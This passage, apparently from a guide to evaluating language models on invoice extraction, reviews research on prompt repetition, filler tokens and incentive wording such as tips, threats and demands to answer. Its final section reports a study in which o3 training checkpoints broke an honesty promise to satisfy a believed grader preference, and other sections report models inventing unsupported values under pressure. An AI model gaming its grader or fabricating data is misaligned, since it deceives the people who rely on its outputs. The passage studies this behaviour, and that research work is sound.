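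Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, put this in terms of blocks. Each block holds the links from the tokens of one copy to the tokens of the same copy or an earlier one. With k copies, there are k(k + 1)/2 such blocks. In k of them, a copy attends to itself, and each token can still use only what precedes it. In the other k(k − 1)/2, every token can use every token of an earlier copy. The share of unrestricted blocks is therefore

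(k − 1) / (k + 1)

which is one third with two copies and two thirds with five. This share describes which tokens can use which others, and accuracy needn't rise along with it.

Kukić and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models to label words in text, for example as parts of a company's name. Such labels often depend on later words. In "Calder Electric Ltd", the model reads "Calder" before "Ltd", which marks it as a company. Repeating the text gave every model a higher average F1 over four datasets than removing the causal restriction, which stops a model from using later words. The difference ranged from 0.1 to 3.1 points. The comparison slightly favours repetition because it uses the number of repeats that worked best for each model. Fine-tuning also trained the models to use the extra copies, so a model that is only prompted may gain less.

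Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested the mechanism more directly. They gave 21 open models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and answer options, which was almost the same as with no passage.

They considered two other explanations for the gap. One was that the order was merely unfamiliar, but five worked examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The other was that the models had forgotten the options by the end of the passage, but they recited the options at least as accurately as when the passage came first.

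Interventions inside the models supported the causal explanation. With the passage first, blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. With the passage last, Ok and Lee replaced the model's internal states for the options with states computed after reading the passage, and accuracy rose by 6.0 points. (They also found no gap in older models that let every token attend to all the others, but a model that guesses in both orders would show no gap either.)

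Repeating just the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%, closing slightly more than half of the gap with prompts that put the passage first. Moving the passage to the front would have closed the whole gap without lengthening the prompt, so it makes sense to check a prompt's order before trying repetition.

Letting the models reason step by step also shrank the gap from 14.7 points to 7.5. The models write this reasoning after the full prompt, so they can compare the options with the passage over many tokens, rather than in the single step they have when they must answer at once.

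### The 47 wins

The best-known experiment on repeating whole prompts is by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and told them not to reason. They used five public benchmarks and two tasks of their own. They ran each of the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the options after the question and once with the options before it. That makes ten tests per model and 70 in all.

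Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt produced 47 wins and no losses, counting a win or a loss whenever the McNemar test gave p < 0.1. The largest gain they describe is on NameIndex, which asks for the 25th of 50 names. The score of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, rose from 21.33% to 97.33% on that task.

The threshold of 0.1 is lenient, since most studies use 0.05 or stricter. If repetition made no difference, about seven of the 70 tests would still be significant by chance, and roughly half of those would be losses. The actual result of 47 wins and no losses is far from that, even though the tests aren't fully independent because they share models and questions.

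The choice of tests matters more. Leviathan and colleagues designed two of the tasks, NameIndex and MiddleMatch, to show the benefit of repetition. In MiddleMatch, the model receives a list of 40 items with many repeats and has to name the one that stands between two others. All seven models gained strongly on both tasks, which probably accounts for 14 of the 47 wins. Another 21 tests put the answer options before the question, which handicaps the unrepeated prompt. Even if repetition won all 35 of these tests, it must also have won at least 12 of the other 35, where about two wins would be expected by chance. The effect therefore isn't limited to tasks designed to show it, but the gains were smaller on multiple-choice tests with the question first.

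A longer input might help by itself, because the model does more computation before answering. To check this, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompts to the length of the repeated version with full stops, which they told the models to ignore. Accuracy didn't improve. On the two list tasks, three copies of the prompt often worked much better than two.

When models reasoned step by step, most of the benefit of repeating the prompt disappeared. Repetition significantly improved performance in 5 of 28 tests, reduced it in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, so this is weak evidence of any gain. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often starts by restating the question, which gives the model a second copy anyway.

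Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, found the same pattern on five text benchmarks. Repeating the question raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, by 3.1 points when it had to answer directly and by 0.7 when the prompt allowed reasoning.

### Tests on newer models

Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2025, on models that are now several generations old. The widest test on newer models is Akhmedova's *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, from orq.ai, a company that provides access to many models. It covered 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four public benchmarks and the two list tasks. Seven of the models reason by default, and they apparently kept reasoning although the system message told them to answer directly.

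The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from sending the prompt twice.

| Benchmark | Six models without reasoning | Seven models with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| NameIndex | +46.0 | +10.4 |
| MiddleMatch | +24.2 | +5.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +6.1 | +4.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | +0.2 | −0.7 |

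The big gains on the list tasks survive in current models that answer without reasoning. GPT-5.4 with reasoning off rose from 26% to 75% on MiddleMatch. On the science questions, repetition made almost no difference. (Akhmedova also gives the average gain on NameIndex over all 13 models as 32 points, but the two groups in the table average out to 27.)

Akhmedova counts 100 significant improvements and 15 significant declines in 170 comparisons, including versions with three copies or a linking phrase. The count is hard to trust because each run reportedly had 100 questions, yet declines of 2 and 3 points count as significant. If three answers go from right to wrong and none go the other way, the McNemar statistic is 3² / 3, or 3, which is below the 5% threshold of 3.84. Either some runs were larger or there was an error in the test. The average gains on the list tasks are too large for this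 to matter much, but the small changes on the other benchmarks could be noise.

Thirteen of the 15 declines were in models with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, lost 8 points on OpenBookQA. Akhmedova concludes that reasoning and repetition compete for the same gains. For GPT-5.4 on MiddleMatch, reasoning alone added 21 points, repetition alone added 49, and both together added 35. But if these runs also included the instruction to answer directly, the results may understate how much reasoning helps.

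The padding control in this experiment doesn't help much either, because it disrupted the model's replies and so can't isolate the effect of extra length. It used random tokens instead of full stops, and GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 93% to 29%. Akhmedova suspects that a content filter blocked some of these requests.

Many invoices reach a model as scanned images. Zhang and colleagues repeated both the image and the question on 12 benchmarks, with reasoning allowed. The average score rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images and is the closest of the 12 to extraction, the score rose by 0.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell by 0.2 for Gemini 3 Flash.

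Allowing reasoning reduced the gain from repeating text but not the gain from repeating images. Repeating the image raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, by 1.3 points when it answered directly and by 1.4 when it could reason first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can restate a question but can't process the image again in light of it.

Repetition doesn't always help, even without reasoning. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026) tested seven open models on MMLU and included a repetition condition. Repetition corrected between 1.1% and 2.7% of the answers and turned between 1.2% and 2.6% from right to wrong. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.6 points.

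### Why repeating only the question may do nothing

A year before Leviathan and colleagues, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) reported in *Asking Again and Again* that repeating the question had no significant effect. They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on 500 questions from each of three reading datasets. Each prompt gave the passage, then the question one, three or five times. Accuracy with five copies of the question was within 3 points of accuracy with one.

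The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of repetition. Shaier and colleagues repeated only the question and put every copy after the passage, so the model still processed the passage before reaching the question. It could already use the whole passage when it processed the first copy of the question, so further copies had little to add. Repeating the whole prompt would have given the model a second copy of the passage to process with the question already in context.

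The tasks also left less room for improvement. GPT-4o-mini already scored 99% on SQuAD's short passages when the question appeared only once. NameIndex requires a model to count through 50 similar items and answer immediately, which is much harder than finding a phrase that matches the question.

One of their results fits the causal explanation less well. Putting the question both before and after the passage let the model process the passage with the question in mind, but accuracy was about the same as with the question only at the end. GPT-4o-mini scored 96% with the question in both places and 99% with it only at the end on SQuAD, and 56% and 58% on HotPotQA, which requires facts from several passages. Perhaps knowing the question in advance helps little when the passage is short and the answer is easy to find. The model also still had to process the early part of the passage without access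 to the later part, which a second copy of the passage would have allowed.

The study could also have missed small gains. If 50 of the 500 answers switch between correct and incorrect, accuracy must change by nearly 3 points for the McNemar test to give p < 0.05. The largest gain, 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on HotPotQA, came in a condition with no passage. A McNemar test on that comparison alone would probably have found it significant, unless nearly half of the answers had switched. But Shaier and colleagues made many comparisons, so one or two such results would be expected by chance.

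The distance between the question and the answer seems to matter too. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied this with questions about images. A model receives an image as hundreds of tokens, which separate the question from the answer when the question comes first. They scored Qwen3-VL-8B on groups of related questions, where one mistake fails the whole group. On one benchmark, it got 35.1% of the groups right when the question came after the image and 27.0% when it came before.

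Putting the question before the image shifted the model's internal states towards concepts in the question as it processed the image. But the model attended little to the question when answering, apparently because the whole image lay between the question and the answer. Asking the question both before and after the image recovered most of the loss.

Repeating the question at the end may therefore help when the instructions come before a long set of accounts, since the only copy would otherwise be many pages from the answer. Adding another copy beside a question that is already at the end probably won't help.

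There is less evidence on repeating a single instruction, such as the date format. The same reasoning suggests that a second copy would help more after a long document than next to the first copy. The most likely benefit is that the model would follow the format more often, which would raise the strict score but not the score by meaning.

### Repeating selected words

If only some parts of a prompt need a second copy, repeating the rest wastes computation. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically selects which tokens to repeat. It picks those the model found hard to predict from the preceding text, on the theory that the surrounding words don't already convey their content. On an invoice, it would probably repeat "CE-20417" but not "the".

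Finding these tokens exactly would take a full run of the model, so Widjaja and colleagues trained a small network to predict them from the model's early layers. The system then adds a line telling the model to pay attention to the chosen tokens, followed by the tokens themselves, which were about 15% of the prompt in the main experiment.

On seven benchmarks, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% when given the prompt once, 68.5% with the whole prompt twice and 68.3% with the selected tokens. Randomly selected tokens worked much less well, so extra text and the line about attention can't explain the whole gain.

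The averages conceal a loss from full repetition on MMLU, shown here as percent accuracy.

| Model | Prompt once | Whole prompt twice | Selected tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.5 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 54.1 | 54.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 74.0 | 72.9 | 75.8 |

Full repetition did best on average, but it lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, by 2.2 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so this drop is unlikely to be chance. An evaluator who used full repetition for every task could make some scores worse.

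Widjaja and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-3B on long prompts. Full repetition added 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, but nothing at 16,000. The selected tokens added 0.9 to 3.8 points at each length.

The method requires access to the model's internal states and a separate training run for each model, so it can't be used on closed models. An evaluator can roughly imitate it by repeating only the field definitions after the document, though Widjaja and colleagues didn't test that.

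### Filler without any content

Padding can help some models on some tasks, although Leviathan and colleagues found that it didn't. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 fairly easy competition math problems right when it had to answer immediately, with no written working. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised the score to 51%, as did stating the problem several times instead.

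Other fillers worked about as well as counting. A row of dots gave 50%, and 300 words of meaningless Latin gave 51%. All conditions used the same problems. If filler had no effect, the chance of a difference as large as the one from counting would be less than one in a million, based on a paired test.

One explanation is that extra tokens give the model more room to compute. At each filler token, the model can work on part of the problem and store an intermediate result for later tokens to use, even though the filler text is meaningless. However, the prompt also described the filler as extra space to process the problem. The model might do better because this description suggests that it should be able to find the right answer, in which case the gain would be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

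Four versions of the prompt separate the two explanations. Without filler or explanation, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2%.

| Version of the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1 |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4 |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1 |
| Explanation promising filler, but no filler | 45.8 |

The score rose whenever the prompt included filler, regardless of how it was labeled, and telling the model to expect filler without including any had almost no effect. This rules out this particular wording effect for Opus 4.5, but it doesn't show what the model computes at the filler tokens.

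Zhang and colleagues found more direct signs that tokens without content can hold useful information. They put a blank white image after a picture and its question, then allowed the answer to use only the blank image. MiniCPM-o 4.5, a small open model, kept most of the accuracy it had with the normal prompt. It had evidently copied information about the picture and the question into its internal states for the blank image. Some fillers worked on one model and failed on another, so finding no gain from full stops doesn't rule out a gain from other text.

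Repeating text can help in two ways: it lets the model process the material again with the question available, and it gives the model more tokens to compute with. In the Opus 4.5 test, filler helped as much as repetition, so the extra tokens could account for the whole gain. The problems involved a lot of arithmetic, where intermediate results are useful. Weaker models tended to gain more from repeated problems than from filler.

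Filler is unlikely to help a model copy a due date from an invoice, because copying needs no intermediate results. It is more likely to help when the model has to calculate a field, such as total consumption from three meter readings, but only if the evaluator has forbidden written working. Otherwise, it makes more sense to let the model show its working.

### When to try it and what it costs

Repetition is most worth testing when a model has to answer without reasoning, the document contains many similar items, and the question depends on their order or position. For example, it is more worth testing on an invoice with 60 near-identical meter readings than on a one-page invoice with a single labelled due date. It is also less worth testing when the model is already allowed ample reasoning.

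A useful experiment compares five versions of the prompt on the same documents:

- the original, with the instructions before the document
- the instructions moved to the end
- the instructions both before and after the document
- the whole prompt twice
- the original with filler of the same length as the second copy

If moving the instructions helps as much as repeating them, the gain came from their position. If filler helps as much as a second copy, the gain probably came from extra computation. If the model benefits from processing the document again, repeating the whole prompt should beat both. The evaluator should also check that the model returns one record per document, since it might answer a repeated request twice. Leviathan and colleagues found no change in the length or format of replies, so duplicate records should be rare.

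Repeating the prompt costs little for short documents. Sending a 2,000-token prompt twice for each of 10,000 invoices adds $16 at $0.80 per million input tokens, the upper end of the prices Akhmedova gives for cheap models. The hardware processes input tokens in parallel, so Leviathan and colleagues measured no extra delay except on Anthropic's models with very long prompts.

A gain measured by repeating short extracts may well not carry over to long documents. Doubling the input quadruples the computation spent on attention and doubles the memory needed to store the processed prompt, and two copies may not fit within the model's limit. The extra length may also hurt performance, as it did for Claude Haiku on Eliav's questions about the Book of Veyra, although two copies of a text aren't the same as one text of twice the length.

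A large gain from repetition shows that the original score understated what the model could do with the same information. Both prompts gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite all 50 names and the question, so its original score of 21.33% understated its ability to find an item in a list by 76 points. If an evaluator uses the original score to claim that a model lacks an ability, the test has under-elicited that ability, and the evaluator should look for other changes that help, such as ordering the prompt better or letting the model reason before it answers.

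A firm that sends each prompt once still needs the lower score, but it could adopt the repeated prompt after checking the gain on documents that weren't used to choose it.

A small gain, or none, is harder to interpret. The model may already have been using everything in the prompt, or the prompt may lack information that repetition can't add, such as the definition of a field.

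## Offering rewards, threatening penalties and stating stakes

Some prompts contain incentive wording, which promises a reward, threatens a penalty or states what is at stake. An evaluator might offer the model $1,000 for getting all five invoice fields right, or warn that someone will lose their job if the due date is wrong. Such wording adds no information about the invoice or the fields, and nobody pays the money.

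The practice spread among users in late 2023, after a social media post reported that GPT-4 wrote longer replies when offered a tip. This was weak evidence that tips help, since a longer reply isn't necessarily more accurate. In May 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin publicized the idea further by saying that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

In an early test, Salinas and Morstatter (2024, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*) added a line about tipping to the end of the prompts for 11 tasks, most of which ask the model to label a short text. The table shows percent accuracy over all the tasks.

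| Added line | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| No tip | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 tip | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Offering a $1 tip raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the largest Llama's by 3, and ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed. The tip may not explain the smallest model's gain, because turning the question into a command, with no tip, raised its accuracy by nearly 8 points.

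### How a promise or threat could change an answer

One possible mechanism is association. In training text, careful work may often follow a remark that something matters, so the same remark in a prompt could make a careful answer more likely. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) gives a similar reason to expect emotional wording to affect models, but notes that there is little research on the mechanism. If association were the main mechanism, most models should improve a little on most tasks.

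Incentive wording can also distract a model, which may respond to the threat instead of the invoice. This would lower the score and be visible in the replies.

Pressure might also make a model more willing to answer, so that it guesses a due date it would otherwise have left blank. An ordinary multiple-choice test can hardly detect this, because every question has a right answer and a wrong guess scores no lower than a blank.

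Finally, a sentence about scores or checks may lead the model to infer how its output will be graded, and the effect would then depend on what it infers. The model might guess at missing values if it infers that every filled field earns credit, but leave them blank if it infers that invented values are penalized.

### Eight incentives on five models

The most careful test of tips and threats is by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* They compared a plain baseline prompt with eight variants:

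- a tip of $1,000 for a correct answer
- a tip of a trillion dollars
- a threat to kick a puppy if the answer is wrong
- a threat to punch the model
- a threat to report the model to HR
- a remark that the question is very important to the user's career
- an email saying that the model must be right in 100 trials out of 100 or face shutdown and replacement
- a story in which the model plays an expert who needs money for a mother's cancer treatment, whose predecessor died for not checking their work, and who will earn $1 billion for doing well

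Meincke and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. They ran every question 25 times under every prompt at temperature 1.0, which gave 4,950 replies per model and prompt on GPQA Diamond and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

Few average scores changed significantly. On GPQA, 5 of the differences from the baseline were significant (4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1 for Gemini 1.5 Flash). For example, the remark about the user's career changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 4.0 points (95% interval 1.4 to 6.5, p = 0.002). On MMLU-Pro, 10 were significant (5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 4 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1 for o4-mini).

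Eight variants and five models make 40 comparisons on each benchmark. If incentives did nothing, a 5% threshold would give about 40 × 0.05 = 2 significant differences. With 40 independent tests, chance would produce 5 or more about 5% of the time, and 10 or more about once in 50,000. The tests aren't independent, because a model's eight comparisons all use the same baseline, and a baseline that was low or high by chance could make several variants look different at once. The 5 differences on GPQA are therefore weak evidence of any effect, but the 10 on MMLU-Pro are hard to attribute to chance alone. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p < 0.00125, and the career result would not meet it.

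Some of the significant differences arose because the Gemini models discussed the email instead of answering the question. This sharply lowered both models' scores on MMLU-Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on GPQA. In an extraction test, the same behavior would show up as a lower parse rate.

The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 points, the only notable gain in the study. The story combines an expert role, a plea, a threat, a reward and an instruction to complete the task fully, so the result doesn't show which part helped. Meincke and colleagues treat the gain as a quirk of one model and conclude that threats and tips don't work as a general strategy.

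### Large swings on single questions

Scores on single questions changed more than the averages did. The largest gains were 36 points on GPQA and 28 on MMLU-Pro, and the largest losses were 28 points on GPQA and 35 on MMLU-Pro. Part of each figure is noise, because these are the extremes of thousands of differences.

If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its score over 25 trials has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points. With 198 questions, eight variants and five models, GPQA gives 7,920 differences. Many involve questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong, where scores vary less. But even if only 200 of the differences came from questions where the model had an even chance, and the wording had no effect, the largest gain would typically be about 39 points.

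The 35-point loss is probably more than noise. With 25 trials per prompt, one model's scores can differ only by multiples of 4 points, so a 35-point difference doesn't fit a single model's trials. It fits the five models' combined trials, since 44 out of 125 is 35.2%. With 125 trials per prompt, the difference between two prompts' scores has a standard deviation of at most about 6 points. If the other extremes are also combined figures, they are also larger than chance would explain, though picking the largest differences still exaggerates the effects.

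Rerunning the selected questions would show how much of each swing remains. Even the part that remains is of little practical use, because Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions a given prompt would help.

### Encouragement, discouragement and stray payment rules

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, also found that promises of money and threats of punishment helped some models and not others. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, putting one of ten short framings before tasks such as programming, summarising and creative writing. Discouraging text lowered performance on every model and made replies shorter. One version told the model that the task was probably too hard for it and that there was "no point in trying hard".

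A judge model gave these scores partly for effort and creativity, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would pick the right date from an invoice. The discouraging text also resembles an instruction to do less, which a model could follow even if incentives had no effect.

Incentives can also enter a labelling prompt by accident, because codebooks for paid annotators often explain how the payment works. Çelebi and Penczynski normally removed such passages from their codebooks, but GPT-5.4 performed about as well when they left the passages in, along with notes on the annotation software. Such distractions seem to be a minor problem for a recent model with a detailed codebook.

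### Separating the threat from the demand to answer

Threats often come with a demand to answer, and the demand, rather than the threat, may change the replies. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested the two separately on 11 models. In each of the 291 tasks, a model had to recognise an unanswerable question, seek clarification of an ambiguous one, or find an error in a draft solution. The threats concerned shutdown, replacement and similar events. The demand was to answer every question and not to refuse, with equivalent wording for the other tasks.

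| Text added to the prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| About 200 tokens of neutral text | No significant change in 10 of 11 models |
| Threat without demand | Within 3 points of the neutral text in all 11 |
| Demand with a harmless message | Significant fall in 8 models, by 5.5 to 26.9 points |
| Demand with a threat | Significant fall in the same 8, by 11.9 to 30.2 points |

The threat alone barely changed scores, while the demand alone lowered them a lot. The 5.5-point fall for Gemma 3 27B has p = 0.015 and would miss the stricter threshold that Kumar applied to the combined condition. Adding a threat to the demand had no consistent effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 9 points when the demand came with a harmless message and 30 when it came with a threat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 27 points with the harmless message and 16 with the threat.

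The harm was mostly that the models declined to answer less often. When the prompt combined the threat and the demand, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy rose by about 1 point on answerable questions but fell from 100% to 15.7% on unanswerable ones.

Kumar calls this a collapse in the models' ability to know what they don't know, but the design can't quite show that. The prompt forbids refusal and the scoring program then marks the model wrong for not refusing, so a model could lose points just by following the prompt. Two Claude models mostly kept their scores, which may mean that they give such instructions less weight. Under either interpretation, the effect matters when evaluating extraction, because an invented value still reaches the database.

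A follow-up experiment varied the strength of the demand. It collected 5,470 replies from eight models, mostly to questions about places that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. The table gives the percentage of replies to these questions that correctly declined to invent an answer.

| Instruction in the system message | Correctly declined (%) |
|---|---|
| No demand | 87.6 |
| Try to answer even if uncertain | 90.7 |
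| Answer directly and never admit to not knowing | 64.7 |
| Always answer, without exception | 53.7 |
| Comply or face replacement | 51.5 |

Most of the fall in the rate came when the instruction first forbade the model from saying it didn't know. Mild encouragement did not lower the rate, and the threat of replacement lowered it by only 2 more points. That threat was for refusing, so it was also a demand to answer. Kumar's separate conditions are the better test of a threat alone.

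Models differed widely. When the prompt told them to answer without exception, rather than making no demand, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 100% and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 98.3% to 31.1%.

The threat appeared to matter more in questions about invented drugs, court cases and hardware, where it lowered the rate from 70.5% to 44.8%. But this part of the study had only 360 replies, spread over eight models and several instructions, and its two scoring methods agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.078).

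### From a correct blank to an invented value

The same problem arises when an extraction prompt requests a field that the document doesn't state. Wang and Song (2026) tested this in *When the Text Is Silent*. For each of 995 famous people, they wrote short texts that name the person but leave out their occupation, age and country. A text might say only that the person has joined a choir. The correct label for each missing field is "cannot determine". As controls, they used the same texts with invented names.

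Wang and Song then added one sentence to the prompt. The speed version told the model to hurry, the threat version said that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project, and the reward version promised a bonus for every specific label. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave a famous person's real attribute without support from the text, minus the rate for invented names.

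| Missing field | Standard prompt | Speed | Threat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

The reward is explicitly for not abstaining, so the rise is expected. The threat concerns only accuracy, and "cannot determine" is the accurate label, yet the threat still raised unsupported occupations by 8.7 points (95% interval 5.6 to 11.8). Wang and Song suggest that the model takes accuracy to mean truth about the person, and so answers from memory. With the standard prompt, 98.6% of the unsupported labels were true of the famous person, so checking them against an outside record would flag almost none of them.

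The incentives mainly affected one model's answers for fields missing from the text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave almost no unsupported labels of this kind under any incentive. When the text stated a fact that contradicted the famous person's life, all three models almost never replaced it with the real one, whatever the incentive.

The equivalent error on an invoice would be giving a well-known supplier's correct head-office address from memory when it isn't printed on the page. Under the standard prompt, a one-sentence reminder that the person might just have the same name as a celebrity removed the unsupported labels. Wang and Song didn't combine the reminder with a threat or reward.

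A required output field can create the same pressure without any threat. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) showed 13 models a social media post with the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its prose answers. In its JSON answers, the rate was 0% when every field allowed a response such as "insufficient evidence" and 100% when the fields were required and had no such option.

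The last schema didn't allow an honest answer, so a model could only invent a value or break the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them in all 40 trials by explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the form. Even when the schema allowed them to report insufficient evidence, the nine open models still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials.

The type of field also affected whether GPT-5.5 invented an answer. Given support tickets with no transcript of the call, it invented the customer's mood, chosen from a fixed list, in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because it could write in the free-text field that none was available. In an invoice schema, a required field with a fixed list of payment methods therefore needs a "not stated" option more urgently than a free-text notes field does.

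### How guessing changes precision and recall

In the earlier example, twenty invoices contained 100 true fields, and the model returned 90 values, of which 72 were right. Suppose the schema also asks for a purchase order number, which none of these invoices has, and the model correctly leaves it blank every time. The evaluator then adds a demand to fill in every field. The model guesses at the 10 fields it had missed, getting 4 right, and invents 12 purchase order numbers.

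| Condition | Returned | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 90 | 72 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Demand, original five fields only | 100 | 76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Demand, all six fields | 112 | 76 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The demand's harm shows up only when the test includes a field that the documents lack. On the original five fields, recall rises by 4 points, precision falls by 4 and F1 stays the same. An evaluator whose invoices all contain every field could therefore adopt a prompt that makes the model invent values when a field is missing.

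F1 can itself reward guessing. If c is the number of correct values, r the number returned and t the number of true fields, then

F1 = 2c / (r + t)

One more guess, with probability p of being right, adds 1 to r and an average of p to c. This raises the expected F1 whenever p > c / (r + t), which is half the current F1. Here the threshold is 72 / 190, or 0.38. A guess with a 40% chance of being right therefore raises the expected score, although a firm paying invoices would usually prefer a blank field.

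*ExtractBench: A Benchmark for Schema-Guided Enterprise Document Extraction* (2026), a separate work from Ferguson and Pennington's benchmark of the same name, gives credit for correct blanks. It scores every single-value field, and a value invented for an empty field lowers both precision and recall. Under that rule, the model gets 92 of 120 fields right without the demand and 84 with it, a fall from 76.7% to 70.0%. But when the document does state the field, a wrong value lowers the score no more than a blank does. A separate count of the absent fields the model filled shows invented values more clearly than any of these totals.

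### Stating what a mistake costs

An evaluator might try to discourage guessing by stating a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and an error loses λ points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which means p > λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.

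In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that they could abstain but would lose points for wrong answers. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and science, and the penalty ranged from 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, and raising the penalty made little difference. As the penalty rose, always abstaining would soon have scored better on the mathematics questions.

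The wording that offers abstention can matter far more than the size of the stake. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on answerable questions, instructing them to answer only if their probability of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

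These models abstained far too often, since they could answer between 35% and 61% of the questions when required to. Larger models may respond better to the threshold. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

When a model extracts data from an invoice, telling it to leave a field blank if the document doesn't state the value is likely to work better than threatening to penalize it for inventing values. The model may also start to skip fields it can read, so recall should be checked afterwards.

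### Beliefs about graders and deliberate low scores

If a model adjusts its answers to what it thinks a grader rewards, what it believes about the grader matters more than the size of a tip. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of adjustment in unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, one on a set in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on a set with those preferences reversed.

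Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of how the documents described the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

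Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt, or recognise it as a test. Models may also disbelieve offers of incentives or recognise them as tests. A model that ignores a trillion-dollar tip may still respond to rewards it believes in, so the flat averages in the tipping experiments don't show that rewards don't affect models. The o3 results, however, come from coding tasks and unfinished models, and don't show how a released model would handle a blank invoice field.

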